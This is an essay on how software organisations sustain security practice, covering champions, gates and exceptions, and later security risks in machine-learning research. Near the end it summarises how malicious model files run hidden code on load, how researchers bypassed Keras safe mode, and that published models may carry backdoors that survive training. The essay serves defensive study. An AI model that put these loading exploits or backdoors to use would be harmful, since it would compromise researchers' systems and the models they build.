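In a penetration test, specialists attack a product with the owner's permission to find its faults. *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?*, by Türpe, Kocksch and Poller, follows a development group for a year from the start of such a test. The group had 37 people in seven teams on three continents, and made a web dashboard for a large software company. Its members had plenty of development experience but said they knew little about security.

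Outside consultants spent two months attacking the product and reading its code. They entered 56 vulnerabilities in the group's issue tracker and rated 24 of them critical. A month later they ran a three-day workshop for 23 members of the group, with hacking exercises and a team challenge. The researchers watched the workshop and read the group's tickets and meeting notes. Six to ten months after the workshop, they interviewed 14 developers and managers, as well as the consultant.

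The group was slow to start fixing the vulnerabilities. Just before the workshop, developers had fixed only 4% of them, and 8 of the 12 questionnaire respondents had not looked at the test results. Developers fixed about 77% in the two months after the workshop and needed more than four months for the rest. Türpe and colleagues could not tell whether the workshop or the release schedule caused the increase in fixes.

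Developers enjoyed the workshop, and some called it an eye-opener. But when the researchers asked them about the biggest changes in how they worked, one replied, "They were not that big." One of the seven teams had added a few general security checks to its checklist, such as a reminder to consider whether a new feature might introduce vulnerabilities. The researchers found no other new security material in the wiki where the group planned and documented its work. One interviewee suggested that everyone was responsible for the product's security, then added "or not?", and nobody could name a specific person who was responsible.

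#### Why the routines stayed the same

The group already had a routine for repairing faults. Each vulnerability was a ticket, and managers counted the tickets and wanted the number to go down. The group had no similar routine for preventing new ones. Product managers ranked new features by expected business value, and they assumed customers couldn't see security, so it didn't appear on the list.

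Managers saw security as a general quality of the product that self-managing teams should look after, and thought training was enough to ensure this. Developers saw that security wasn't on the list and that they had no extra time for it, and they expected no credit for doing it. "If we did not do it, nobody would notice," one said. Managers therefore left prevention to the developers, who were waiting for managers to ask for it.

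The workshop didn't help with this problem. The consultant taught developers a lot about attacks but said little about how to fix the faults or fit security into the group's work. The consultant also argued for security in a way that nobody in the group did, but left after the workshop. Türpe and colleagues point out that the group had no "security buddy", the kind of adviser that Microsoft gave its product teams. A champion might have filled the gap, but would have faced the same obstacle as everyone else if the champion's work wasn't on the feature list.

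In *Can security become a routine?*, Poller, Kocksch and colleagues (2017) appear to describe the same group, so the two papers should count as one case. They call the group's response a "stabilization routine", in which developers dealt with the reported vulnerabilities but went on building features as before. Members of the group agreed that something needed to change, yet defended the structure that prevented it. They may have had good reasons to like that structure, which let managers decide what to build and developers decide how to build it. A new security requirement could have reduced the freedom of both.

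The case shows that awareness and a successful round of repairs are not enough to change routines. It can't show how often this happens, and the group had no champion or embedded engineer. It is still a useful warning for a company that plans to start a champion network with a hacking workshop, because the developers' enthusiasm was a poor predictor of what they would do six months later.

### Champions without support

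Gutfleisch and four colleagues studied what happened when a large e-commerce company appointed security champions in its five software development teams. They used OWASP's maturity model to measure how far each team had adopted recommended security practices, and held 15 interviews with champions and developers.

Adoption varied widely between the teams. The champions also differed in their security knowledge and commitment to the role, but they agreed that the company's security experts and management gave them too little support. Gutfleisch and colleagues concluded that, besides appointing individuals, a company needs commitment from the whole organisation, including resources and people who can help.

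The researchers' conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison between teams does not prove it. If all five teams lacked support, that alone can't explain why some did better than others. The champions' knowledge and commitment may explain part of the difference. Better support might have improved results in every team, but the researchers had no well-supported teams for comparison.

If adoption depended on the champion's own commitment, it would be fragile. A team whose keen champion kept its threat models up to date for two years may stop making them a month after the champion changes jobs. The maturity model measures which practices a team has adopted, not whether colleagues would continue them without the champion.

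Other research suggests that this lack of support is common. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026), a systematic review, found that developers who do security work alongside their usual tasks often lack specialised knowledge and have no specialist to consult. In *A Mixed-method Study on Security and Privacy Practices in Danish Companies* (2021), a developer who had attended security training once or twice said that management "was not so pleased" about the time it took. Another had never heard security mentioned when starting a job and received no training later.

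A company can also appoint champions mainly for appearances. OWASP's *Four Approaches to Security Champions Programs* describes an unnamed company that wanted to show its stakeholders progress. The company had plenty of guidelines and checklists but gave its champions no training, time or budget, and OWASP classes the programme as a failure.

Research on privacy offers a more hopeful result. *We are a startup to the core* (2022) summarises an earlier study, which found that "privacy champions", developers who make a point of defending users' privacy at work, could improve their organisation's privacy culture if the company and their peers supported them. The researchers interviewed the champions, who may have overestimated their own influence, and many had probably cared about privacy before anyone gave them a title.

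### Two companies after a takeover

Lopez and colleagues studied developers at two UK companies over two and a half years. They observed people at work, interviewed them and ran workshops. Twenty-three developers contributed directly to the analysis. Security was not the main concern in either company's software. Larger firms bought both companies in 2016, and both new owners placed more emphasis on security, but developers reacted very differently.

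The first company makes workforce management software. Its new owner took away developers' direct access to live systems and expanded security training. Developers found some of the changes annoying but generally accepted the reasons for them. The company's principal engineer began writing security standards for code, and the teams ran weekly automated tests for common vulnerabilities. A product owner then added the problems to the teams' ordinary work lists. The office had a string of flags marking important milestones, and one read "bcrypt", a method for protecting stored passwords.

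While working on a related feature, a tester at this company tried something unusual, unprompted, to see what would happen and found a flaw that could have exposed clients' data. The fix wasn't in the team's current plan, but colleagues agreed that it should take priority. The team pushed for time to work on it and bypassed its normal process to finish quickly. This is probably the study's clearest example of a security norm, although it shows how the team reacted to one alarming flaw rather than what it did every week.

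The second company built custom software for clients. Before the takeover, its engineers had discussed risks with clients and built in security from the start of a project. Afterwards, consultants gathered the requirements, a separate security team became involved, and design choices needed more approvals. One developer said they now thought about compliance, whereas before they had been "thinking about practically how you develop a secure system". New access controls caused frustration, and developers found ways around them.

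At the second company, more enforcement may have weakened an existing norm. The evidence for that norm is mainly the engineers' memories, and people who have lost some freedom may remember the past too fondly. Still, a central team that introduces a gate should ask what developers already do voluntarily, because a form could replace a useful discussion with a client.

Individual enthusiasm also depended on circumstances. One developer had learned to find vulnerabilities in an earlier job, where the team had to run a scanner. After a promotion at the workforce software company, the developer had less time and said, "I am not looking for these holes or problems." An engineer at the second company had led a successful project with strong encryption and was still interested in the subject, but had less influence over newer projects and was considering a less active role in security.

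Lopez and colleagues suggest from cases like these that a company's position on security may matter more than individuals championing it. Developers felt able to influence security when clients or managers made it a priority. Without that support, even developers with the skill and conviction felt less able to start security work.

The researchers also identified five ways developers respond to a security problem: they follow others, guide a colleague, explore the subject, direct the work, or worry because they feel unable to act. The same person may respond differently in different situations. A champion without authority could easily end up worrying, but worry can be useful if colleagues notice it. In an example from Lopez and colleagues, a team under pressure accepts a risky design, sees that one engineer is uncomfortable, and persuades the product owner to schedule a repair.

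Lopez and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that developers took more interest in security, and worked more securely, when security team members worked alongside them. That supports the idea of an embedded engineer but doesn't show what happens when the engineer leaves. Their own study covers only two companies, both adjusting to new owners, and they warn against assuming that other small and medium-sized firms behave the same way.

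### When the policy is the problem

A team can also have a strong norm that is insecure. *Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture* (Becker, Parkin and Sasse, 2017) analysed survey answers from 608 employees of a large company. One person in the operations division wrote that it was "best practice" for teams to share logins to certain systems, because individual logins might not work.

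A champion who only repeats the password policy to that team is asking colleagues to stop working whenever their logins fail. If the champion gets the logins repaired, the team no longer has a reason to share them. Becker and colleagues therefore want champions to question policies and negotiate workable ones, as well as promote sensible policies.

The survey asked employees what they would do in realistic dilemmas, such as having to send data when the secure method was unavailable. The researchers used the answers to assess each person's attitude to security policy and usual way of solving problems. Some employees relied on rules and existing systems, some on themselves and some on their colleagues. Others, whom the researchers called "fatalists", felt that their own actions made little difference.

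Most employees had a good attitude to policy, but in the operations division 55% of those with the strongest security attitude were fatalists. Someone can understand the rules, care about security and still regard it as another department's job. Such an employee would probably score well on a training test.

Few people in the company relied on their colleagues to solve security problems, which is discouraging for anyone trying to establish a shared expectation. One who did planned to respond to an unlocked, unattended computer by using it to email the team and promise everyone ice cream in the owner's name. The owner would learn from the joke that colleagues expect people to lock their screens, without the security department getting involved.

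The researchers also found that about 43% of the employees who relied on themselves added written comments to their answers, compared with 25% of those who relied on rules. That is another reason not to choose only rule-followers as champions. Becker and colleagues recommend different kinds of champion for different divisions.

This recommendation is sensible but untested. The researchers surveyed general employees at one company, at one time, about hypothetical situations. They did not appoint champions who challenged policy and then check whether behaviour changed.

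### The value of meeting the security team

For *What Keeps People Secure is That They Met The Security Team*, Hielscher and Parkin (2024) interviewed 15 full-time security awareness managers in Europe. The title is one manager's opinion, not a finding of the study. This manager thought that meeting someone from the security team in their first days would keep new employees secure, and that the training they receive would not.

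That may be true, since a developer who has met a security engineer knows someone to write to when something looks wrong, and may feel less foolish about asking. It would also support using champions and embedded engineers, whom developers meet every day. But Hielscher and Parkin didn't compare employees who had met the security team with employees who hadn't.

Their better-supported finding is that companies seldom know whether an awareness campaign has changed behaviour. The managers mostly measured how many people opened an article or attended an event, what employees thought of it, and how many reported a fake phishing email. One considered an article successful if more than 10% of people had read it or reacted to it. Only five of the 15 mentioned changing behaviour or raising awareness as a goal, and several admitted that they didn't know how to measure their success meaningfully.

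Organisers of a champion network can make the same mistake if they rely on meeting attendance and satisfaction with training, which are easy to measure. The workshop in Türpe and colleagues' study would have scored well on both, yet most of the group's routines had not changed months later.

Hielscher and Parkin also describe a manager whose team had started asking why employees broke the rules. Sometimes employees did so because the official process was broken and they had no other way to do their work. The manager concluded that better communication would never fix this, and instead worked with security operations staff on such problems. This agrees with Becker and colleagues' argument about unworkable policies.

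### What companies report now

More recent accounts describe many of the same obstacles. Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter (2025), in *Challenges in Developing Secure Software*, interviewed 19 developers, architects and managers at 12 companies in Germany. They counted how often each difficulty came up:

| Difficulty | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Security is complex | 12 |
| High costs | 7 |
| Extra workload | 6 |
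| Low awareness of security | 6 |
| Conflicts with other priorities, especially features | 5 |
| Too few experts | 3 |

Costs, workload and conflicting priorities together came up 18 times, three times as often as low awareness. These counts are a rough guide to what people talked about and don't measure which problem does the most harm. One manager said the company had no security expert and would probably benefit from having one full-time in the team, which is the role of an embedded security engineer.

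Mattukat and colleagues nevertheless see awareness as the starting point, partly because managers and customers who don't see the need for security are reluctant to pay for it. In the penetration-test study, developers became more aware but still had no time for preventive work. The two studies are compatible if those who set budgets and priorities are the people who most need convincing. A company might then get more from a workshop for five product managers than from one for 23 developers, though neither study tested this.

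*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a one-day meeting of ten security practitioners from eight companies in September 2025. Participants similarly said that leaders can set expectations, but that a practice lasts only when developers believe it is worthwhile and that the company supports it. They also said that developers are more likely to adopt practices that fit into their existing work. They had found simulated attacks on their own companies effective for getting executives to invest in security.

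Participants worried that AI tools could weaken teams' existing habits. Some teams at several of their organisations focused on shipping quickly rather than fully understanding the code they produced. Many junior engineers relied on AI-assisted coding and often lacked a basic understanding of networks and build systems, which made it harder to explain why a security practice mattered.

If the participants are right, the norm of careful code review could disappear without any visible change in compliance. Where a company requires a colleague to approve every change, its records look the same whether that colleague reads the code for 20 minutes or 20 seconds. Ten practitioners' impressions can't show how common this is, and AI coding tools have improved considerably since the meeting. A company could check its own teams by putting a few harmless but obvious faults into proposed changes, with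 the managers' agreement, and counting how many the reviewers notice.

### Does the culture come before the champions?

Companies with champions may have better security habits because the champions changed the culture, or because companies with a good culture are more likely to appoint champions and let them do their work. In its 2022 survey, DORA, Google's research programme on how organisations build and run software, found that organisations with high-trust cultures, where people can report a problem without expecting blame, made greater use of security practices. But a survey at a single point in time can't show whether the trust or the practices came first.

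An invented example shows how misleading a simple comparison can be. Take 100 companies, half with high trust and half with low trust. Suppose that developers do security work unprompted in 60% of the high-trust companies and 20% of the low-trust ones, and that champions make no difference at all. High-trust companies are more likely to have champions:

| | Companies with champions | Where developers do security work unprompted | Companies without champions | Where developers do security work unprompted |
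|---|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | 40 | 24 | 10 | 6 |
| Low trust | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| Total | 50 | 26 (52%) | 50 | 14 (28%) |

Companies with champions look almost twice as good, even though the champions had no effect. The difference disappears when high-trust companies are compared only with one another. Culture could also explain part of the gap BSIMM found between firms with and without champions.

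Studies of individual companies give some support to the view that the company's priorities come first. At the workforce software company, the new owner put more emphasis on security, and engineers were developing standards and regular tests afterwards. In the penetration-test study, outsiders introduced new knowledge without changing managers' priorities, and routines stayed much the same. The e-commerce company appointed champions without giving them enough support, and the results were uneven.

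The study of privacy champions suggests that champions can improve a culture that already supports them. At Visma, teams seemed to discuss security problems more openly after the company asked champions and developers for their views. Champions and culture probably influence each other. For example, a manager who trusts the team might give the champion time, and if the champion finds a serious fault, the manager is then more willing to give time to the next champion.

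The randomised trial described earlier could test this if the company also measured trust and management support in each team at the start, and observed the teams again after the champions had moved on. If habits changed only in the teams that started with high trust, that would be good evidence that champions depend on the culture. None of the studies here did this.

### The conditions for lasting change

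None of these studies showed that a team kept its new habits after its champion or embedded engineer left. Most of the evidence about what makes change last therefore comes from places where some condition was missing and change was limited. Such evidence can suggest that the condition matters, but not that meeting it would be enough to make change last.

| Condition | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
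| Managers give security time and priority | Missing in the group that Türpe and colleagues followed and, according to the champions, in the company that Gutfleisch studied. Developers in the study by Lopez and colleagues were more active when managers or clients made security a priority | Moderate: separate studies agree, but they are small and rely heavily on interviews |
| Champions can get help from specialists | Champions at the e-commerce company lacked it, and developers in other studies report the same problem | Moderate evidence that the problem is common, weak evidence that solving it changes norms |
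| Preventive work is on the team's ordinary list of tasks | The penetration-tested group fixed the faults in its tracker but did little preventive work, which nobody had listed | Weak: mainly one case |
| Someone remains responsible after the outsider leaves | Nobody in that group could name such a person | Weak: the same case, with no comparison |
| The rules are workable | Employees described to Becker and colleagues how they got around rules that stopped them from working | Good evidence that the problem exists, but nobody measured norms after a rule was repaired |
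| Developers think the practice is worthwhile and support one another | Privacy champions and the practitioners at the 2025 summit said so | Weak: mostly the opinions of people who already favour security |

The evidence is strongest for managers giving security work time and priority, which a company can do without buying anything. The web shop's managers could put a threat model for the refund page on the same list as the page and set aside hours for it. Once the champion has moved to another team, the managers could stop adding threat models to the list and see whether the developers add them.

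## Which decisions still need an independent security team?

An independent security team should make some decisions even when the product team has good security habits. A team's judgement is weak when other people would suffer the harm, when nobody could undo a mistake, when the team gains by taking the risk, or when one of its members could be the attacker. Most software changes meet none of these conditions, and sending them all to an outside board mainly slows the team down.

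### Four conditions for independent review

**The harm falls on others.** Suppose the web shop's invoice team wants its service to read the whole customer database because that's simpler than requesting one record at a time. An attacker who broke into the invoice page could then copy every customer's details. The team gets the simpler design, but customers and the other teams that use the database bear most of the risk.

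**Nobody can undo the mistake.** The shop's data team wants to publish a file of past orders, with the names removed, for outside researchers. If somebody works out who the customers are, the shop can take the file down but can't recall the copies. Teams usually learn by releasing something and fixing the problems they find, but that doesn't work here. An AI company that loses control of a model's weights can't recall the copies either.

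**The team gains by taking the risk.** Suppose a refund page has a known flaw, and the product manager wants to launch it before the holiday sales anyway. The team would benefit next week, while a breach may never happen, or may happen after the manager has changed jobs. Even an honest manager could easily underestimate the risk, so someone else should decide whether to waive the requirement to fix the flaw before launch.

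**A team member could be the attacker.** A dishonest developer, or an outsider using a developer's stolen login, could change the code that chooses which bank account receives a refund and send the money to their own account. Security training doesn't help with this, and a skilled developer may be better at hiding the change.

An independent security team may reject too many requests, because people blame it for a breach but rarely for a feature that arrived three months late. A senior manager who answers for both sales and security should therefore settle disputes.

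### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person controls all of it. In software, someone other than the author has to approve a change, as in Microsoft's code reviews. Version 4.0 of PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, applies this rule when a company reviews its own software by hand before release. The reviewer can't be the author and must know secure coding, and management must also approve the change.

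Duties can be separated without the central security team. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends meeting this requirement through review by a colleague, recorded in the team's development platform. That makes it harder for one dishonest developer to act alone. But a colleague on the same team is working to the same launch date, so someone outside the team still needs to make the decision about the flaw in the refund page.

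### What outside approval costs

The best evidence against gates concerns change advisory boards, which are groups of managers and specialists who approve changes before release. In its 2019 research, DORA found that approval by a board or senior manager outside the team slowed software delivery. It found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes.

DORA attributes this partly to the size of releases. If a team finishes ten changes a week and the board meets every two weeks, changes wait a week on average and the team releases 20 at once. If the new version breaks, the developers have to search 20 changes for the cause instead of one. Board members may also not know the code well enough to understand what a change will do.

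Forrester's *The New Change Management* also reports that referring every change to a board does not correlate with better availability or fewer failures. Many companies in its research still referred every change, regardless of risk.

Both findings are good reasons not to send routine changes to a board, but they are weaker evidence about security. A failed change is usually one that disrupts the service and needs a quick repair, whereas an invoice page could show customers each other's bills for a year without any disruption. The findings are also correlations, and DORA notes that organisations often add approvals in response to failures. If companies with fragile systems are more likely to have boards, a simple comparison could understate the boards' benefit.

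Even DORA keeps a role for the board in business decisions that need senior approval, such as whether to launch sooner and accept more risk. The decision about the refund page is one of these.

Gates can also encourage people to avoid them. Google's security staff warn that product teams may launch quietly, and developers at one company that Lopez and colleagues studied found ways around new access controls. Neither account shows how often this happens. A company could get some idea by comparing its releases with its approvals.

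### Autonomy and control in large organisations

The conflict is sharper in companies with many self-managing teams, because each team wants to choose how it works while the company remains responsible for all of them. *An Empirical Perspective on Security Challenges in Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (van der Heijden, Broasca and Serebrenik, 2018) reports ten interviews with members of five teams at the Dutch bank Rabobank. The teams belonged to a division with more than 50 critical banking applications, and security officers outside the teams set the requirements.

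Some of the interviews support gates. The interviewees reported little security testing beyond general security assessments and a required penetration test for highly classified systems. A business analyst said that security got no specific attention unless someone above the team enforced it, partly because many developers were contractors who did exactly what they were asked. When a product owner (the person who decides what a team works on) wouldn't spare time for security, the team relied on another manager to say that the security feature was required before launch, which gave developers an argument the product owner had to accept.

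The same interviews show how outside control goes wrong. One manager with experience in several teams still found the security requirements too complex and ambiguous. Staff left assessments feeling that they and the security officers were "chasing different goals". Local, regional and global officers sometimes made conflicting requests about the same system. Teams were more accepting when an officer worked closely with them and had time to explain the reasons.

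It's hard to tell from ten interviews whether the gates made up for the teams' lack of interest or helped cause it by making security look like the officers' job. But a bank that removed the gates in the hope that interest would follow would take a considerable risk with its customers' money.

Van Dort and van der Kleij describe a similar trade-off in *Balancing Agility, Operational Business Requirements and Cybersecurity in a Large Public Organization*. Self-steering teams are more responsive and innovative, but they make cybersecurity more fragmented.

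#### Giving capable teams more freedom

One possible compromise is to give more freedom to teams that have shown they can build secure software. Nägele, Schenk and colleagues propose this in *Balancing Autonomy and Control*, with a scoring method they developed through 28 interviews with 18 experts from 15 companies. The product owner and a security engineer from outside the team rate how much protection the product needs. The company also rates the team's security ability and how far it uses standard components, tools and procedures. Each of the three ratings adds −2, −1, +1 or +2 to the score. A total above 1 gives the team high autonomy, and one below −1 gives it low autonomy.

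A payments team could start with −2 because its product needs very high protection. Full marks for ability and standardisation would bring its total to 2 (−2 + 2 + 2), which gives it high autonomy. Nägele and colleagues allow this deliberately, because a team that could never earn more freedom would have less reason to improve. One expert was uneasy about teams with low autonomy working on products that need high protection, and suggested giving such products to more capable teams. An auditor warned that a good total could hide a serious weakness in one area.

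The score also treats ability as a remedy for every kind of risk. A capable team makes fewer honest mistakes, but it may still have a dishonest member or a manager with a bonus at stake. A company could use the score to decide how often specialists review a team's ordinary work, and still send decisions that meet the four conditions to someone outside the team. Nägele and colleagues had not yet tested the method in practice when they published it.

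### How many firms enforce their gates

Many firms in the BSIMM study have both gates and champions, but far more have gates than enforce them. Black Duck's *BSIMM14* (2023) credits a firm with having gates if it has chosen points in development at which to collect security results, even if the central team only gives an opinion on them. It credits a firm with enforcing gates only if every project must meet the conditions or go through a defined exception process, and the firm tracks the exceptions.

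Weir and colleagues give percentages for 2015 to 2020, based on each firm's last assessment in that period. The later figures come from Black Duck.

| | 2015–2020 | BSIMM14, 130 firms | BSIMM15, 121 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has identified gates | 88% | 118 (91%) | 109 (90%) |
| Enforces gates and tracks exceptions | 43% | 71 (55%) | 72 (60%) |
| Has created or enlarged a champion group | 39% | 71 (55%) | 67 (55%) |
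| Requires security sign-off before release | Not given | 77 (59%) | 69 (57%) |

In BSIMM15, at least 37 firms had gates without getting credit for enforcing them. Of the 121 firms in the study, 72 enforced gates and 67 had a champion programme, so at least 18 had both. The real number is probably higher, since about 40 firms would have both if the two practices were unrelated.

Enforcement has become more common since 2015–2020, although the participating firms were not the same in both periods. Black Duck links the growth to automation in the delivery pipeline. Automation may also explain why Weir and colleagues found that security professionals were doing less policing.

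Sign-off before release is usefully divided between the central team, which approves the criteria, and a named person responsible for the risk, who signs. A company may also require that person to acknowledge any unfixed critical vulnerabilities.

The sixteenth edition kept the same list of activities, but Black Duck gave no figures for gates when it announced the results.

### An example of delegated authority

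Take an invented company with 100 teams, a champion in each, and six central security specialists. Its developers submit 2,000 changes a month. If the specialists spent half an hour on each change, they would need 1,000 hours, more than the roughly 960 hours that all six work in a month. The company therefore divides the approvals by risk:

| Risk | Example | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Low | New wording on the invoice page | The team's champion, or another trained colleague if the champion wrote the change |
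| Medium | A new way for customers to search their invoices | Two people other than the author: the team's champion and a champion from another team |
| High | A change to the account that receives refunds | A central security specialist who hasn't worked on the product |

Nägele and colleagues have security engineers support some teams and review others, but ban them from reviewing products they have worked on. This keeps engineers from approving their own advice.

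#### Who sets the risk level

The product owner and a central specialist agree on which parts of the product are sensitive, and review the list every year. The central team then programs the pipeline to label each change's risk according to the files and settings it affects. Authors and champions can raise the label, but only the central team can lower it, so that a team in a hurry can't call its refund code low-risk.

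Some decisions are always high-risk, including publishing customer data, giving a service access to another team's database and waiving a security requirement. The central team also rejects any risk label based only on the size of the change, because deleting one line can remove the check on who owns an invoice.

Suppose 85% of the changes are low-risk, 13% are medium-risk and 2% are high-risk. The central team gets 40 high-risk changes a month and can spend three hours on each, or 120 hours in total. It also reads a random 5% of the low-risk changes to find wrong labels and risky work that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces. Those 85 changes take 20 minutes each, which adds another 28 hours. The total of about 148 hours is less than one specialist's working month.

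Champions do more of the work than before. Each month, a champion gives about 17 low-risk approvals at 15 minutes each and about five medium-risk approvals at half an hour each. That takes nearly seven hours, or about 40% of the month's time for a champion who has four hours a week for the role. A company that adds these approvals without giving champions more time will probably get careless approvals.

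Urgent repairs also need a quick approval route. If the shop is under attack at night, two people can approve a reversible repair and a specialist can review it the next morning. DORA advises making the ordinary process fast enough for emergencies, which would reduce the need for a special route.

The company should introduce release blocking gradually. Black Duck describes a central team that first explains the conditions for release and collects results, then enforces the conditions once most teams know how to pass. DORA found that teams performed better when they clearly understood how to get a change approved, even if the process was traditional.

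#### How exceptions expire

Suppose the invoice team uses a PDF library with a known vulnerability, and the fixed version breaks the page. The team asks to release anyway. A central specialist grants a 30-day exception, provided the library runs on a separate server that can't access the customer database. The record lists the reason, the temporary protection, the expiry date and the product owner, who is responsible for the repair.

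The pipeline sends a reminder a week before the exception ends. After day 30 it blocks new releases of the invoice page, except for repairs. The product owner can ask for one extension, but a more senior manager has to sign it and the specialist has to check that the separate server is still isolated.

If teams received ten new exceptions a month with no expiry date and nobody closed any, 120 would be open after a year. With a strict 30-day limit, about ten would be open at any time. Black Duck warns that granting exceptions without proper consideration defeats the purpose of checking, so extensions shouldn't be automatic. But if 15 teams ask for the same exception, the central team should review the rule before blaming the teams.

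## How does machine-learning research differ from product engineering for security work?

Machine-learning researchers take many of their biggest security risks long before a release, often in experiments that never lead to a product. By the second day of a project, a researcher may have run a stranger's code on the company's computers and saved a dozen copies of a valuable model. If the team later drops the project, it will never go through a release review.

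An attacker doesn't have to wait for a release to steal an AI model. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

### One experiment from idea to result

Suppose a researcher at an AI company wants to know whether a new training method makes a language model better at arithmetic. The researcher downloads a model, a set of maths problems and a small library for graphing training progress.

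The libraries and published models used in machine-learning research can be harmful. The Open Source Security Foundation's guide *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* (2025) describes an altered graph library that secretly sends training data to an attacker. It also warns of published models with a hidden backdoor, which can survive further training. A security process built around product releases would check the libraries in the product, but a graph library used to watch training never becomes part of one.

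The researcher then writes the code in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and notes and lets the researcher run the code one piece at a time. To reach the company's data, the researcher pastes in an access key. A credential scanner would probably catch the key if the researcher submitted the notebook to the shared code repository. But the scanner never runs if the notebook stays on a shared drive or the researcher emails it to a colleague.

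The training job runs on a cluster, a large group of computers that many researchers share. If the job has the researcher's permissions, and the researcher can open every colleague's files, the altered graph library can open them too. A release review examines what the product does for customers, so reviewers have little reason to ask what a training job could read months earlier.

A training job saves intermediate copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't waste the whole run. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so 20 checkpoints take up 2.8 terabytes. The later checkpoints may be nearly as capable as the finished model. A release gate might protect the copy that goes to customers while the other 19 remain in a folder that the whole research department can open.

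Finally, the researcher shares the results with colleagues or publishes a paper, perhaps with the code and weights. The code might still contain the access key, and the company can't recall published weights. Publication is the step most like a product release, so a required security review could work well here, provided somebody reads the code as well as the paper. But if the method doesn't improve the model's arithmetic, the researcher may not publish a paper, so the review may not happen.

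### Why much research code never reaches a gate

Most experiments test whether something works, and only the successful ones can reach a product. Suppose a team runs 200 experiments a year, each with a newly downloaded model, and five lead to a product. A release gate would cover 2.5% of the downloaded models.

If one download in a hundred were malicious, the team could expect to load two malicious models a year. There would be only about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) that any of the five experiments at the gate included one, and by then the hidden code would already have run. The true rate is probably much lower for a team that uses well-known models, but nearly all the downloads would still never reach the gate.

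When a successful experiment moves into a product, an engineer might rewrite the research code and keep only the model's weights. Reviewers could then approve well-written new code without noticing a backdoor in the weights, which they can't read the way they read code.

Some product engineering measures don't depend on a release. If the cluster gives each job access only to its own project's files, the restriction protects failed experiments as well as successful ones. A secure default like this probably suits research better than a release gate.

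### Why loading a model file can run hidden code

A model file can contain instructions as well as data. Most machine-learning work uses Python, whose built-in tool for saving objects is called pickle. A pickle file holds a list of steps for rebuilding the saved object, and Python carries out those steps when someone loads the file. An attacker can add a step that starts another program, which might copy the researcher's access keys. The model can still load as usual, so the researcher has no reason to suspect anything.

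*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined whether newer formats and settings solve this problem. PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, has a setting that loads the weights and blocks most other content. But the researcher then needs separate code that defines the model's structure, and the risk returns if that code comes from the same stranger. The ONNX format allows only a limited set of operations, which makes hidden code unlikely. It works well for running a finished model but is less flexible for training one, which is what the researcher wants to do.

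Keras, another toolkit, describes models in a text format and has a "safe mode" that is meant to block hidden code. Digregorio and colleagues made a file that, in place of part of the model, named a Python function for running commands. Keras ran the function when it loaded the file. After the developers limited which functions a file could name, the researchers used Keras's own functions to switch safe mode off.

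Researchers found six vulnerabilities in Keras and Skops, a library for saving simpler kinds of model. The developers fixed them, but Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer ones. Google's security team told the researchers that "models are code" and that loading an untrusted model is like running untrusted code.

#### Scanners and warning labels

Hugging Face, a website where people share models, scans uploaded files. Several weeks after the vulnerabilities became public, Digregorio and colleagues got permission to upload an example of each. The site labelled three of the six files "Unsafe", left one unlabelled, and labelled two "Safe" although none of the scanners supported their format. The site also labelled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" if they contained a certain type of custom layer. A researcher who often sees such false alarms may start to ignore the label,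 as developers do with a noisy code scanner.

Many people use models that already have a security warning. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security company had flagged. They found 3,757 of them (22%), in more than 5,000 projects. One flagged sentiment-analysis model had more than 655,000 downloads and 24 new models trained from it, and it appeared in 82 public applications.

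Nguyen and colleagues then looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models. None of the patterns included checking where the model came from or removing anything harmful, and developers often bypassed safety settings.

These results probably overstate the danger in some ways. A flagged model may be harmless, as the Hugging Face test showed. A company could also check models before its staff can download them, and those checks wouldn't appear in the code. Nguyen and colleagues left out test files because they wanted to study production code. Researchers may be less careful in a quick experiment than in code they expect others to use, but this study can't show whether they are.

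### What researchers are rewarded for

Employers and colleagues judge researchers largely on their results and how quickly they get them. Security work rarely improves a result, and stealing a model's weights doesn't make the result wrong. Product developers have deadlines too, but customers may complain about an insecure product or stop using it, so the team has some reason of its own to care about security.

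Research can also be especially sensitive to small delays, because each experiment often depends on the last. A researcher who runs one experiment a day can complete 20 in 20 working days. If each experiment also needs a security approval that takes a day, the researcher completes only 10, and would have a strong reason to find a way around the approvals.

Researchers also expect wide access to one another's work. They may need a colleague's code, data and weights to find out why that colleague's model did better, and sharing these may help others notice a mistake or avoid repeating a failed experiment. But wide access also gives an attacker more ways in. If each person with access has a 1% chance a year of losing control of their login, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does in a year is about 10% with 10 people and about 95% with 300.

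Many researchers come from fields such as statistics or physics and may never have taken a security course. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) attributes practitioners' low security awareness partly to how little universities teach about securing machine-learning systems. OpenSSF says that data scientists and AI engineers know much less about security, on average, than traditional software developers, and cites a 2024 survey on security education.

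### How machine-learning practitioners think about security

#### The older studies

Early studies mostly covered attacks on the models themselves. In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. In an evasion attack, someone gives a trained model an input designed to cause an error.

For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected their machine-learning systems from adversarial attacks. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that most of the machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure these systems.

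Boenisch and colleagues (2021) studied practitioners' awareness of security and privacy. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* reports that almost two thirds of the participants rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks in the study. Kakkad and colleagues add that functionality took priority and security received little attention.

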